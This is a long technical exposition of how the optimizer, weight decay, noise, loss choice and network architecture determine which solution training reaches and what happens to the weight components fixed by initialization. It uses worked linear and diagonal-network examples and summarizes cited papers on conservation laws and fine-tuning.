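Adam and similar optimizers divide each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. A common simplification, sign descent, keeps only the sign of each coordinate. Suppose the only training input is $(2,1)$, with target 3, and the weights start at zero. Gradient descent moves along $(2,1)$ and ends at $(1.2, 0.6)$. Sign descent moves along $(1,1)$, which is outside the data span, and ends at $(1,1)$. The difference between the two solutions, $(-0.2, 0.4)$, lies in the null space, so sign descent has added a null-space component that the initial weights did not have. As a result, the model predicts $-1$ on $(1,-2)$ instead of 0.

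*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) proves that with one training example and weights starting at zero, sign descent ends at the solution whose largest absolute weight is as small as possible. For several examples, *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) proves that if some multiple of $\text{sign}(X^Ty)$ fits the data, Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp converge to it from zero.

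They used this to construct a problem in which adaptive methods fail. The first feature of each input is its label, 1 or −1, the next two are always 1, and each remaining feature is nonzero in only one example. AdaGrad gives the first three features the same positive weight $\tau$. On a new input with label $y$, it outputs $\tau(y+2)$, which is positive for either label. The minimum-norm solution classifies new inputs correctly as long as the training set has more than a third as many positive examples as negative ones.

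But moving away from the minimum-norm solution can also help. *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) reports simulations in which adaptive methods ended at other solutions and often classified new data more accurately than gradient descent.

Adaptive methods shift the null-space part of the weights but do not erase its initial value. As with gradient descent, two runs whose initial weights differ by a null-space vector $g$ still differ by $g$ at the end, because they have identical gradients and therefore identical updates if the updates depend only on gradients. In the example above, sign descent reaches $(1,1)$ from zero and $(2,-1)$ from $(1,-2)$. Weight decay can erase the difference because its updates depend on the weights.

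If a coordinate is zero in every training example, such as a pixel that is always black, the gradient for its weight is always zero. Adam without weight decay then leaves that weight at its initial value, just as gradient descent does. This depends on the choice of coordinates, since Adam can move the weights along an unused direction that combines several coordinates.

The effect of weight decay on an unused coordinate depends on whether Adam rescales the decay. If the optimizer applies decay separately from the rescaling, as AdamW does, each step multiplies the weight by $1-\eta\lambda$. If the penalty is part of the gradient, Adam rescales it too. Since the penalty is the only gradient on that coordinate, the first steps have a size of about $\eta$ however small $\lambda$ is, provided the gradient is well above Adam's stabilizing constant. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.02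 then gets close to zero within a few dozen steps.

Some rescalings leave the frozen component unchanged. In *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?*, Yoshida and Nitanda (2025) write a rescaled update of the first layer as a matrix, the preconditioner, times a combination of training inputs. If the preconditioner is a positive power of the inputs' covariance matrix, it maps the data span to itself and the component stays frozen. Adam's preconditioner is diagonal and generally does not map the data span to itself.

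Muon, an optimizer that Qu and colleagues compare with Adam, also preserves the frozen component in a linear model if it is used without weight decay. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and makes the singular values of each update nearly equal. Each row of the update is still a combination of the gradient matrix's rows, which are weighted sums of the layer's inputs. In a linear model those inputs are the training data, so the updates stay in the data span.

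### Noise

Wu and colleagues point out that minibatch noise cannot move the weights out of the data span. Random errors in the targets cannot do so either.

Isotropic noise, which has the same variance in every direction, moves the frozen component. If each step adds independent noise with standard deviation $s$ to every weight, the frozen component takes a random walk, and after $t$ steps each of its coordinates has drifted by about $s\sqrt t$. With $s = 0.001$, the drift is about 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 1 after a million. No gradient pulls the component back, and the same was true in the repeated perturbations that Poggio and colleagues studied.

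With weight decay, the drift levels off at about $s/\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$, or 0.07 for $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$. The initial component decays as before, so after several multiples of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, a new random component has replaced it.

Noise in the inputs works differently. Adding fresh noise $\xi$ of variance $s^2$ to each coordinate of $x$ gives an average squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\,(w\cdot(x+\xi)-y)^2 = (w\cdot x-y)^2 + s^2\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

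The last term is a weight decay penalty. On average, noisy inputs therefore shrink the frozen component.

### Cross-entropy

For a label $y = \pm1$, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$. If a linear model can classify every training example correctly, larger weights in the same direction always lower the loss further, so the weights grow forever. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under gradient descent

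$$w(t) = \hat w\log t + \rho(t).$$

Here $\hat w$ is the smallest weight vector with $y_i\,w\cdot x_i \ge 1$ for all training examples. Its direction is the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the nearest training examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. Every gradient still lies in the data span, so the frozen component is part of $\rho(t)$ and never changes, though its share of the weights shrinks as the rest grows.

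A simple example shows how slowly this happens. The model has a single training input $(1,1)$ with label 1, and its initial weights $(1,-1)$ lie entirely in the null space. The example uses the exponential loss $e^{-w\cdot x}$ instead of cross-entropy, since the two behave almost identically once an example is well classified. Under gradient flow, the output on the training input at time $t$ is exactly $\log(1+2t)$.

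| Training time $t$ | Output on $(1,1)$ | Length of the frozen component relative to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 14% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 21.4 | 9% |

Reducing the ratio to 1% would take until $t \approx 4\times10^{86}$.

Soudry and colleagues correctly conclude that the limiting direction does not depend on initialization, unlike in least squares. But the classification of particular inputs can depend on the initial weights throughout any practical training run. The input $(-0.9, 1.1)$ is a tenth of the training input minus $(1,-1)$. The maximum-margin direction assigns it to the positive class, but its output, $0.1\log(1+2t) - 2$, becomes positive only after $t \approx 240$ million. The output on $(1,-1)$ stays at 2 for all $t$.

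They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and the norm of its last layer grew from 13.6 after 50 passes through the data to 27.5 after 4,000. If the frozen component had stayed constant in size, its share of that norm would have fallen by only about half. Validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9% over the same period.

The optimizer affects both how fast the weights converge in direction and which direction they converge to. For the exponential loss, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that step sizes chosen to compensate for the vanishing gradients reduce the error in the direction from order $1/\log t$ to order $\log t/\sqrt t$. Adam converges to a different direction, which *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) describes as minimizing the largest weight instead of the Euclidean norm.

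The following table lists what each rule does to the frozen component. All rows except the third describe linear models.

| Training rule | Fate of the frozen component | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, minibatch SGD, momentum, Muon | Unchanged | None |
| Weight decay toward zero | Shrinks to zero | $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps |
| Small weight decay in a homogeneous network with large initial weights | Initial weights shrink, but the network stays at the kernel solution until a late switch | $(\log\alpha)/(\eta\lambda)$ steps |
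| Decay toward the starting weights | Unchanged | None |
| Sign descent, Adam without decay | Shifts by an amount independent of its initial value; unchanged on coordinates that are always zero | While the model is fitting the data |
| Isotropic noise in the updates | Drifts at random | Drift grows as $\sqrt t$ |
| Isotropic noise with weight decay | A new random component replaces it | $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps |
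| Cross-entropy on separable data | Unchanged, but a shrinking share of the weights | Share falls as $1/\log t$ |

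## Two-layer linear networks: frozen weights, changing function

In a one-layer linear model, the weights are the slopes of the function, so a weight that never moves is also a slope that never changes. This stops being true as soon as a second trained layer reads the first. The smallest example is a network with two inputs and a single hidden neuron,

$$f(x) = v\,(a x_1 + b x_2).$$

Its slope is $va$ along $x_1$ and $vb$ along $x_2$. The network can compute only linear functions, but it is not linear in its parameters, because $v$ multiplies $a$ and $b$.

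Train it by gradient flow on a single example with input $(1, 0)$ and target 1, and let $e = 1 - va$ be the remaining error. Then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = e\,v, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = 0, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = e\,a.$$

The weight $b$ multiplies $x_2$, which is zero in every training example, so $b$ stays frozen. But $v$ multiplies $b$ and changes during training, so the slope along $x_2$ changes too.

The amount of change depends on where $v$ ends. The equations give $\frac{d}{dt}(v^2 - a^2) = 2eva - 2eva = 0$, so the difference $\delta = v^2 - a^2$ keeps its initial value throughout training. At the end $va = 1$, and for a positive $v$ these two conditions give

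$$v_\infty^2 = \frac{\delta + \sqrt{\delta^2 + 4}}{2}.$$

The table compares three starting points. The lazy prediction comes from the formula for kernel models, with the network's initial kernel.

| Initial $(a, b, v)$ | $\delta$ | Slope along $x_2$ before | After | Lazy prediction | Kernel at the training input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.02 to 2 |
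| $(0, 1, 10)$ | 100 | 10 | 10.0005 | 10 | 100 to 100.02 |
| $(10, 1, 0)$ | −100 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 to 100.02 |

When all weights start at 0.1, the kernel at the training input grows a hundredfold during training, so the network learns features. The slope along $x_2$ grows tenfold, and the lazy formula's value for it is off by a factor of five. The formula holds fixed the ratio of the kernel between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which is $ab$, to the kernel at the training input, which is $v^2 + a^2$. In the network, this ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.05 during training.

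With $v = 10$ the network is lazy and the slope hardly moves. With $a = 10$ and $v = 0$ the network is just as lazy, but its slope rises from 0 to 0.1 because the kernel connects the two inputs even though they are orthogonal. Lazy training therefore makes the change in slope predictable but doesn't prevent it.

The effect is larger in deeper networks. Advani and Saxe reduced the training of a deep linear network with one output, starting from small weights, to a vector $z$ with one entry per input direction and a single number $u$ that multiplies all of them. The entries of $z$ for directions missing from the data are frozen, but the slope of the function along each direction is $u z_i$, and $u$ grows during training. Their conclusion that deep linear networks have a frozen subspace much like shallow ones is therefore correct for $z$ but not for the function. In a chain of four single-neuron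 layers with every weight starting at 0.1, the slope along $x_2$ goes from 0.0001 to 0.1.

### When the trained network is the minimum-norm solution

Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, treat any number of inputs, hidden neurons and outputs. Their network computes $VU^Tx$, where $U$ holds the first-layer weights and $V$ the second-layer weights. They split $U$ into a part $U_1$, which reads the data span, and a part $U_2$, which reads the null space:

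$$U = \Phi_1 U_1 + \Phi_2 U_2.$$

The columns of $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ are orthonormal bases of the data span and the null space. The gradient for $U_2$ is zero, so if training fits the data, the end-to-end weights are

$$U_\infty V_\infty^T = \hat\Theta + \Phi_2\, U_2(0)\, V_\infty^T,$$

where $\hat\Theta$ is the minimum-norm solution. In a one-layer model, the second term contains only initial weights. Here it also contains $V_\infty$, which depends on the whole training run.

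The second term vanishes if the initial weights satisfy two conditions:

$$V(0)\,U_2(0)^T = 0, \qquad U_1(0)\,U_2(0)^T = 0.$$

The condition on $V$ means that the initial function is flat along the null space, which would be enough in a one-layer model. The condition on $U_1$ keeps it flat. In the case of one output and the training input $(1,0)$, let $a$, $b$ and $v$ now be vectors with one entry per hidden neuron. Then

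$$\frac{d(v\cdot b)}{dt} = e\,(a\cdot b), \qquad \frac{d(a\cdot b)}{dt} = e\,(v\cdot b).$$

A nonzero value of either product changes the other, so they stay at zero only if both start there. The start $(10, 1, 0)$ in the table has $vb = 0$ but $ab = 10$, so its slope along $x_2$ doesn't stay at zero.

With two hidden neurons, both conditions can hold while $b$ is nonzero. Suppose one neuron has $a = v = 0.1$ and $b = 0$, and the other has $a = v = 0$ and $b = 1$. Training leaves the weight $b = 1$ unchanged, but this weight never affects the network's output, and the network ends at the minimum-norm solution.

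If all weights start at zero, the conditions hold, but the network never learns because each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights as a factor. Gruber and Avron (2024), in *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias*, point out that this saddle point is enough to show that the loss is not convex. The network does learn if the weights start close to zero. If $a$, $b$ and $v$ all start at a small value $\varepsilon$, the final slope along $x_2$ is also about $\varepsilon$, and the time to fit the example grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

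Choosing weights that satisfy the conditions exactly requires knowing the null space of the data, but random weights in a wide network satisfy them approximately. Min and colleagues drew all weights of a network with $h$ hidden neurons with variance $h^{-2\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is above 1/4 and at most 1/2. They proved that, with high probability, the trained network's distance from the minimum-norm solution is at most of order $h^{-(2\alpha - 1/2)}$, which is $1/\sqrt h$ for $\alpha = 1/2$. The bound stops shrinking with width at $\alpha = 1/4$, where the random initial function keeps its size as the network widens. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the size of the targets, so the guarantee may need a very wide network.

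A network can reach the minimum-norm solution this way without lazy training. For example, with $\alpha = 1/2$ and a single training input of length 1 with target 1, $\lVert v\rVert^2$ and $\lVert a\rVert^2$ both start near 1 in a very wide network and must reach $\sqrt2$ to fit the target. The kernel at the training input therefore grows by about 41%, however wide the network is. The features change substantially, but the network still ends near the solution that a one-layer model would reach when initialized at zero.

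### Quantities that training cannot change

The constancy of $v^2 - a^2$ is an instance of a general law. Let neuron $k$ of a two-layer linear network with one output have input weights $w_k$ and output weight $v_k$, and let $r_i$ be the residual on example $i$. Under gradient flow,

$$v_k\frac{dv_k}{dt} = w_k\cdot\frac{dw_k}{dt} = -\sum_i r_i\,v_k\,(w_k\cdot x_i).$$

So training never changes $v_k^2 - \lVert w_k\rVert^2$, whatever the data. This balance between layers is the closest thing in a two-layer network to the frozen component of a linear model.

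Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, distinguish quantities that stay constant for one dataset from conservation laws, which stay constant for every dataset. In the one-neuron network, $b$ is constant only because $x_2$ is zero in training. With other data, $b$ and $v^2 - a^2$ both change, and only $v^2 - a^2 - b^2$ stays constant. A one-layer linear model has no conservation laws, since a suitable dataset can push its weights in any direction.

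Conservation laws come from symmetries. Scaling a neuron's input weights up and its output weight down by the same factor leaves the function unchanged, and this symmetry gives the law that $v_k^2 - \lVert w_k\rVert^2$ stays constant. In a linear network, mixing neurons can also leave the function unchanged. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) uses this symmetry to derive an additional law for each pair of neurons. With one output, the law for neurons 1 and 2 is that $v_1v_2 - w_1\cdot w_2$ stays constant.

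Marcotte and colleagues give a way to check that the list of conservation laws is complete. They start from the gradient directions that all possible training examples could produce at a given setting of the weights. A conserved quantity can't change along any of these directions. It also can't change along any new direction produced by alternating between two of them, much as a driver can move a car sideways into a parking space by combining steering with rolling forward and backward. They therefore add these new directions, called Lie brackets, until no more appear. If the weights have $D$ dimensions and the resulting directions span $k$ of them (and $k$ is the same at all nearby settings), there are exactly $D - k$ independent laws.

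For a two-layer linear network with $r$ hidden neurons, the count is

$$\frac{q\,(2r + 1 - q)}{2},$$

where $q$ is the smaller of $r$ and the total number of inputs and outputs. This assumes that the two weight matrices, stacked together, have full rank. A network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output has 1,100 weights and 1,045 laws, so from any given start, the weights can only move within a 55-dimensional set. A ReLU network of the same size, without biases, has one law per neuron, 100 in total. Marcotte and colleagues proved that neither network has any others. For deeper networks, they have only numerical evidence.

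In the one-neuron example, the laws determine where training ends, because the frozen $b$, the constant $\delta$ and the fit to the target give three equations for three weights. Usually there are too few equations to determine the endpoint, and Marcotte and colleagues call the laws a "weak" form of implicit bias.

*Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) extends the count to the building blocks of modern networks. A skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output, changes none of the laws, because it doesn't change the gradient with respect to the block's weights. In a single-head attention layer, $QQ^T - KK^T$ stays constant for the query and key matrices, and the same kind of law holds for the value and output matrices. With several heads, these laws hold for each head, but nobody knows whether there are more. The analysis leaves out normalization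 layers, which practical transformers have.

Unlike the frozen component, conserved quantities drift when the learning rate is finite. In the one-neuron network, $b$ stays constant under gradient descent with any learning rate $\eta$, while each step multiplies $\delta$ by $1 - \eta^2e^2$. For SGD, Marcotte and colleagues proved that the expected drift is at most proportional to the number of steps times the square of the learning rate, if the gradients stay bounded. They confirmed the dependence on the learning rate with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but only over 50 steps.

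Other changes to the training rule do more damage:

- Weight decay shrinks a quadratic law such as $\delta$ as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, twice the rate at which it shrinks the frozen component, so long training pushes the layers toward balance.
- Momentum leaves fewer laws, and *Keep the Momentum* (2024) shows that these involve the velocity of the weights and the time as well as the weights themselves.
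- For sign descent, the simplified version of Adam, numerical tests on two-layer linear networks found no laws at all, except in the case of one input, one hidden neuron and one output.

### How imbalance sets the training regime

The balance between layers also determines how lazy the network is. In the one-neuron example, the kernel at the training input satisfies

$$v^2 + a^2 = \sqrt{\delta^2 + 4(va)^2}.$$

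As the output $va$ rises from 0 to the target $y$, the kernel grows from $|\delta|$ to $\sqrt{\delta^2 + 4y^2}$. If $|\delta|$ is much larger than $2|y|$, the kernel hardly changes. If $\delta$ is zero, it grows in proportion to the output. Min and colleagues show that the loss falls at a relative rate of twice the kernel, so imbalance also makes training faster.

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved the one-neuron network exactly for data that vary equally in all directions, and found that the sign of the imbalance also matters. Let $w$ be the vector of input weights and $\beta = vw$ the slopes of the function. With equal learning rates in both layers, the conserved quantity is $\delta = v^2 - \lVert w\rVert^2$.

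They call a start with a large positive $\delta$ "upstream", because the earlier layer does most of the learning. The kernel is then nearly $\delta\,x\cdot x'$, a multiple of the kernel of a one-layer model, and the slopes follow the same path as in ordinary linear regression. With a balanced start near zero, $w$ first turns toward the target direction and then grows, so the network learns features from the beginning. In a "downstream" start, where $\delta$ is large and negative, the output weight adjusts quickly while $w$ hardly turns, and the network fits the data as well as it can along its initial direction. If that direction cannot fit the data well enough, $w$ then slowly rotates over a time proportional to $|\delta|$, so the network looks lazy at first and learns features late.

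Kunin and colleagues proved that when the data leave some directions undetermined, the final slopes are a compromise between having a small norm and keeping the initial direction. If the initial function is very small, upstream and balanced starts lead to the minimum-norm solution, while downstream starts mostly preserve the initial direction. For example, the start $(10, 1, 0)$ in the table above has input weights $(10, 1)$ and ends with slopes of about $(1, 0.1)$, which point the same way.

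For a single neuron, the theorem follows from facts already established and is not a new selection rule. The input weights $w$ change only within the data span, and $\delta$ fixes the size of the output weight once $w$ is known. The frozen component still determines the outcome, but through $w$ instead of through the slopes.

A wider linear network has one such $\delta$ for each neuron. Kunin and colleagues found that networks that narrow from input to output become lazy when all the $\delta$s are large and positive, while networks that widen become lazy when all the $\delta$s are large and negative. Both kinds learn features if the $\delta$s approach zero. In ReLU networks, by contrast, an upstream initialization can speed up feature learning.

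### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

So far the initial weights have been arbitrary or random. In fine-tuning, the first layers come from earlier training and compute useful features, while the output layer, or head, is usually new. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows that training these layers and the head together can worsen predictions on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data, for the same reason that the slope along $x_2$ changed above.

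Suppose the correct rule is $x_1 + x_2$ and pretraining has found the right feature, $a = b = 1$. The new data are again the single input $(1, 0)$ with target 1, and the head starts at $v = 0$. Linear probing, which trains only the head, ends at $v = 1$ and predicts every input correctly. Fine-tuning also trains $a$ and stops at $v \approx 0.79$ and $a \approx 1.27$. This fits the training example but predicts 0.79 rather than 1 on $(0, 1)$. If fine-tuning starts at $v = 3$ instead, $v$ ends at about 2.85, and the prediction on $(0, 1)$ is almost three times the correct value. In both cases $b$ is still 1, so the error on $(0, 1)$ comes entirely from $v$.

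Stopping early doesn't help, because $v$ never passes through 1. Since $v^2 - a^2$ stays at $-1$, if the head that started at 0 reached 1, $a$ would be $\sqrt2$ and the output on the training input would be 1.41. Kumar and colleagues use the same balance law to prove a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are good and the head starts far from the right one, the error outside the data span stays above a positive bound throughout fine-tuning.

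Their remedy is to train the head first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, the network already fits the data after the first stage, so the second changes nothing. When the pretrained features are imperfect, fine-tuning can fit the new data exactly but linear probing generally can't, so each method does better on a different kind of test.

Experiments with deep networks showed this trade-off. On test images like the training images, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy, linear probing 82.9% and the two-stage method 85.7%. On ten shifted test sets, such as photographs for a network trained on sketches, the averages were 59.3%, 66.2% and 68.9%. Linear probing beat fine-tuning on all but the two shifted sets that most resembled the training data. Later work has mostly found the same pattern. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), fine-tuning CLIP, a model pretrained on images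 with captions, raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 68.35% to 81.30% but lowered it from 77.60% to 65.60% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of the same kinds of objects. *One Last Attention for Your Vision-Language Model* (2025) reports that adapting only the last stage of such a model works worse than full fine-tuning on ImageNet but better on most shifted sets. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) addresses the same problem by restricting updates to the span of the pretrained features. The evidence for the two-stage method is less consistent, and *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) found it generally ineffective when there were few training examples.

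Kumar and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly, since the accuracy figures don't show that it is the one in the linear model. As the theory predicts, fine-tuning did worse on average than linear probing (61.3% against 67.1%) even when they used the shifted test data to choose the stopping time and learning rate. They then measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of individual animal images. The average distance was 0.0188 for images like the training data and 0.0167 for shifted ones, and the two-stage method reduced both to about 0.001. The difference between the two kinds of image under fine-tuning has the predicted sign but is small. In the linear model, features in the null space don't move at all. Some movement is expected here because shifted photographs still have a lot in common with the training images, but their features moved 89% as far as the others.

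## What replaces the minimum-norm rule when features are learned

The fully connected two-layer linear networks of the previous section can learn features and still end near the minimum-norm solution. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, proved that those with one output reach it exactly in the limit of vanishing initial weights. Feature learning alone therefore does not replace the minimum-norm rule, but arranging the weights differently can, even if the model still represents the same functions.

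### Diagonal linear networks

A diagonal linear network gives each input coordinate its own hidden units, with no connections between coordinates. In the version that Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) analyze in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{p} \beta_i x_i, \qquad \beta_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2.$$

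Every linear function has this form, so the model can represent the same functions as ordinary linear regression. All the weights start at the same value $\alpha$, which makes the initial function zero.

Let $g_i$ be the sum over training examples of the residual times the $i$-th input coordinate. Gradient flow on the squared loss then gives

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -2g_i u_i, \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = 2g_i v_i.$$

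One weight of each pair grows while the other shrinks, and their product stays at $\alpha^2$. The coefficient changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\beta_i}{dt} = -4\,(u_i^2 + v_i^2)\,g_i = -4\sqrt{\beta_i^2 + 4\alpha^4}\;g_i.$$

In ordinary linear regression, the factor in front of $g_i$ is the same constant for every coordinate, but here it depends on the coefficient. If $\alpha$ is large, the term $4\alpha^4$ dominates, the factor hardly changes, and training is lazy. If $\alpha$ is small, a coefficient that has already grown changes much faster than one that has not.

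For a single training example with input $(2, 1)$ and target 2, the interpolating solutions satisfy $2\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 2$. The minimum-norm solution is $(0.8, 0.4)$, a multiple of the input. When $\alpha$ is small, both coefficients soon grow exponentially, and the exponent for $\beta_1$ is twice as large because its input is twice as large. While $\beta_1$ grows by a factor of about $1/\alpha^2$, from the order of $\alpha^2$ to 1, $\beta_2$ grows by a factor of only $1/\alpha$ and reaches about $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the end point therefore approaches $(1, 0)$, the interpolating solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients).

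| Initial weight $\alpha$ | Final coefficients | Length of the null-space part | Prediction on $(1,-2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | (0.800, 0.400) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.803, 0.394) | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | (0.829, 0.342) | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 0.1 | (0.952, 0.097) | 0.339 | 0.759 |
| 0.01 | (0.995, 0.010) | 0.436 | 0.975 |
| Approaching 0 | (1, 0) | 0.447 | 1 |

The input $(1,-2)$ is orthogonal to the training input, so an ordinary linear model that starts at zero predicts 0 there however long it trains. The diagonal network also predicts 0 there before training, but with a small $\alpha$ it predicts almost 1 afterward, because training creates a null-space component that the initial function did not have.

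### The penalty as a function of scale

Integrating the equations for $u_i$ and $v_i$ gives

$$\operatorname{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{2\alpha^2}\right) = -4\int_0^t g_i\,ds.$$

The vector $g$ is always a weighted sum of training inputs, so the right side lies in the data span. The null-space part of the transformed coefficients on the left therefore stays fixed throughout training, although the coefficients themselves can leave the data span.

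Woodworth and colleagues looked for a function whose gradient is this transformed vector and found

$$Q_\alpha(\beta) = \alpha^2\sum_{i=1}^{p} q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = z\operatorname{arcsinh}(z/2) + 2 - \sqrt{z^2+4}.$$

At the interpolating solution with the smallest $Q_\alpha$, the gradient of $Q_\alpha$ must be a weighted sum of the training inputs. Otherwise, a small move within the set of solutions would lower $Q_\alpha$. Because $Q_\alpha$ is strictly convex, only one interpolating solution has this property. The trained coefficients also have it, so if gradient flow fits the data, it ends at the interpolating solution that minimizes $Q_\alpha$.

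Near zero, $q(z)$ is about $z^2/4$, and for large $|z|$ it grows like $|z|\log|z|$. When $\alpha$ is large, the ratios $\beta_i/\alpha^2$ are small, so the penalty is approximately proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. When $\alpha$ is small, the penalty is approximately $\log(1/\alpha^2)$ times the $\ell_1$ norm. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) uses $\alpha$ to tune the penalty in experiments with 10,000 coefficients and 2,000 examples.

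Woodworth and colleagues proved that a moderately large $\alpha$ is enough to approximate the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, but that approximating the one with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm can require an exponentially small $\alpha$. The input $(2, 1)$ is an easy case because its coordinates differ by a factor of two. For the input $(2, 1.8)$ with the same target, $(1, 0)$ still has the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, but training from $\alpha = 0.01$ leaves $\beta_2$ at about 0.30. Reducing $\beta_2$ to 0.01 would require an $\alpha$ of about $10^{-10}$.

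In least squares, training ends at the interpolating weights closest to the initial weights. Woodworth and colleagues showed that gradient flow here minimizes a different penalty from the distance to the initial $u$ and $v$. The distance penalty approaches the $\ell_1$ norm much faster as $\alpha$ shrinks. For the input $(2, 1)$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the closest interpolating weights have $\beta_2 \approx 0.0003$, while gradient flow ends at $\beta_2 \approx 0.010$.

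Whether a small initialization helps depends on the true coefficients. If only $r$ of the $p$ true coefficients are nonzero and the inputs are random, minimizing the $\ell_1$ norm requires on the order of $r\log p$ examples, while minimizing the Euclidean norm requires on the order of $p$. But if the true coefficients in the two-coefficient example were $(0.8, 0.4)$, a large initialization would find them and a small one would not.

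### Bregman divergence from the start

The least-squares result and the diagonal network are both cases of a theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues. It replaces the distance from the initial weights with a Bregman divergence. For a strictly convex function $\psi$, the Bregman divergence of $w$ from $w_0$ is

$$D_\psi(w, w_0) = \psi(w) - \psi(w_0) - \nabla\psi(w_0)\cdot(w - w_0).$$

This is the height of $\psi$ at $w$ above its tangent plane at $w_0$. It is zero only if $w = w_0$. For $\psi(w) = \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$ it equals half the squared distance between $w$ and $w_0$, but for most other choices of $\psi$, swapping $w$ and $w_0$ changes its value.

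The theorem is about mirror descent, which applies the gradient step to $\nabla\psi(w)$ instead of to $w$:

$$\nabla\psi(w_{t+1}) = \nabla\psi(w_t) - \eta\nabla L(w_t).$$

Each mirror descent step adds a weighted sum of training inputs to $\nabla\psi(w)$, so the null-space part of $\nabla\psi(w)$ never changes. If training fits the data, the weights end at the interpolating solution with the smallest divergence from $w_0$. Under gradient flow, the coefficients of a diagonal network follow continuous-time mirror descent with $\psi = Q_\alpha$.

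This form also covers initial functions other than zero. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ start at different positive values, their initial product replaces $\alpha^2$, and training minimizes the divergence from the initial coefficients. Suppose the products are 0.0001 and the initial coefficients are $(0.1, -0.2)$, which lie in the null space of the input $(2,1)$. An ordinary linear model would keep this null-space component and end at $(0.9, 0.2)$, so its prediction on $(1,-2)$ would stay at 0.5. The diagonal network ends at about $(1.03, -0.06)$ and predicts 1.16.

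If a coordinate is zero in every training input, its $g_i$ is always zero, so, unlike the slopes of a fully connected network, its weights and coefficient still keep their initial values. As with Adam, this does not extend to unused directions that combine several coordinates.

The result for diagonal networks is exact only for gradient flow. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $u_iv_i$ by $1 - 4\eta^2g_i^2$, which gradually reduces the effective $\alpha^2$. The learning rate can therefore change the end point, which it cannot do in least squares.

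For fully connected networks, Azulay and colleagues point out that no suitable $\psi$ exists. They found a way around this by letting time run at a variable speed, which changes when the network reaches each point but not the path it follows. If the layers start exactly balanced, with initial coefficients $\beta_0 \neq 0$, training minimizes

$$\lVert\beta\rVert^{3/2} - \tfrac32\,\lVert\beta_0\rVert^{-1/2}\,\beta_0\cdot\beta$$

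over the interpolating solutions. As $\beta_0$ shrinks, the second term vanishes, which leaves the minimum-norm solution. The reason this network does not favor sparse solutions is that it has no preferred axes. Rotating the inputs and the first-layer weights together leaves its outputs unchanged, whereas the architecture of a diagonal network singles out the coordinate axes.

### The shape and signs of the initial weights

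Woodworth and colleagues also let the initial weights differ between coordinates, with $u_i$ and $v_i$ both starting at $\alpha s_i$. Each $\alpha^2$ in the penalty then becomes $\alpha^2s_i^2$. At large scale, training minimizes $\sum_i \beta_i^2/s_i^2$, which penalizes coordinates with larger initial weights less. Doubling the initial weights of the second coordinate then moves the end point for the input $(2,1)$ from $(0.8, 0.4)$ to $(0.5, 1.0)$. The effect fades at small scale, where the same doubling at $\alpha = 0.01$ gives $(0.98, 0.04)$, and the limit as $\alpha \to 0$ is still $(1, 0)$.

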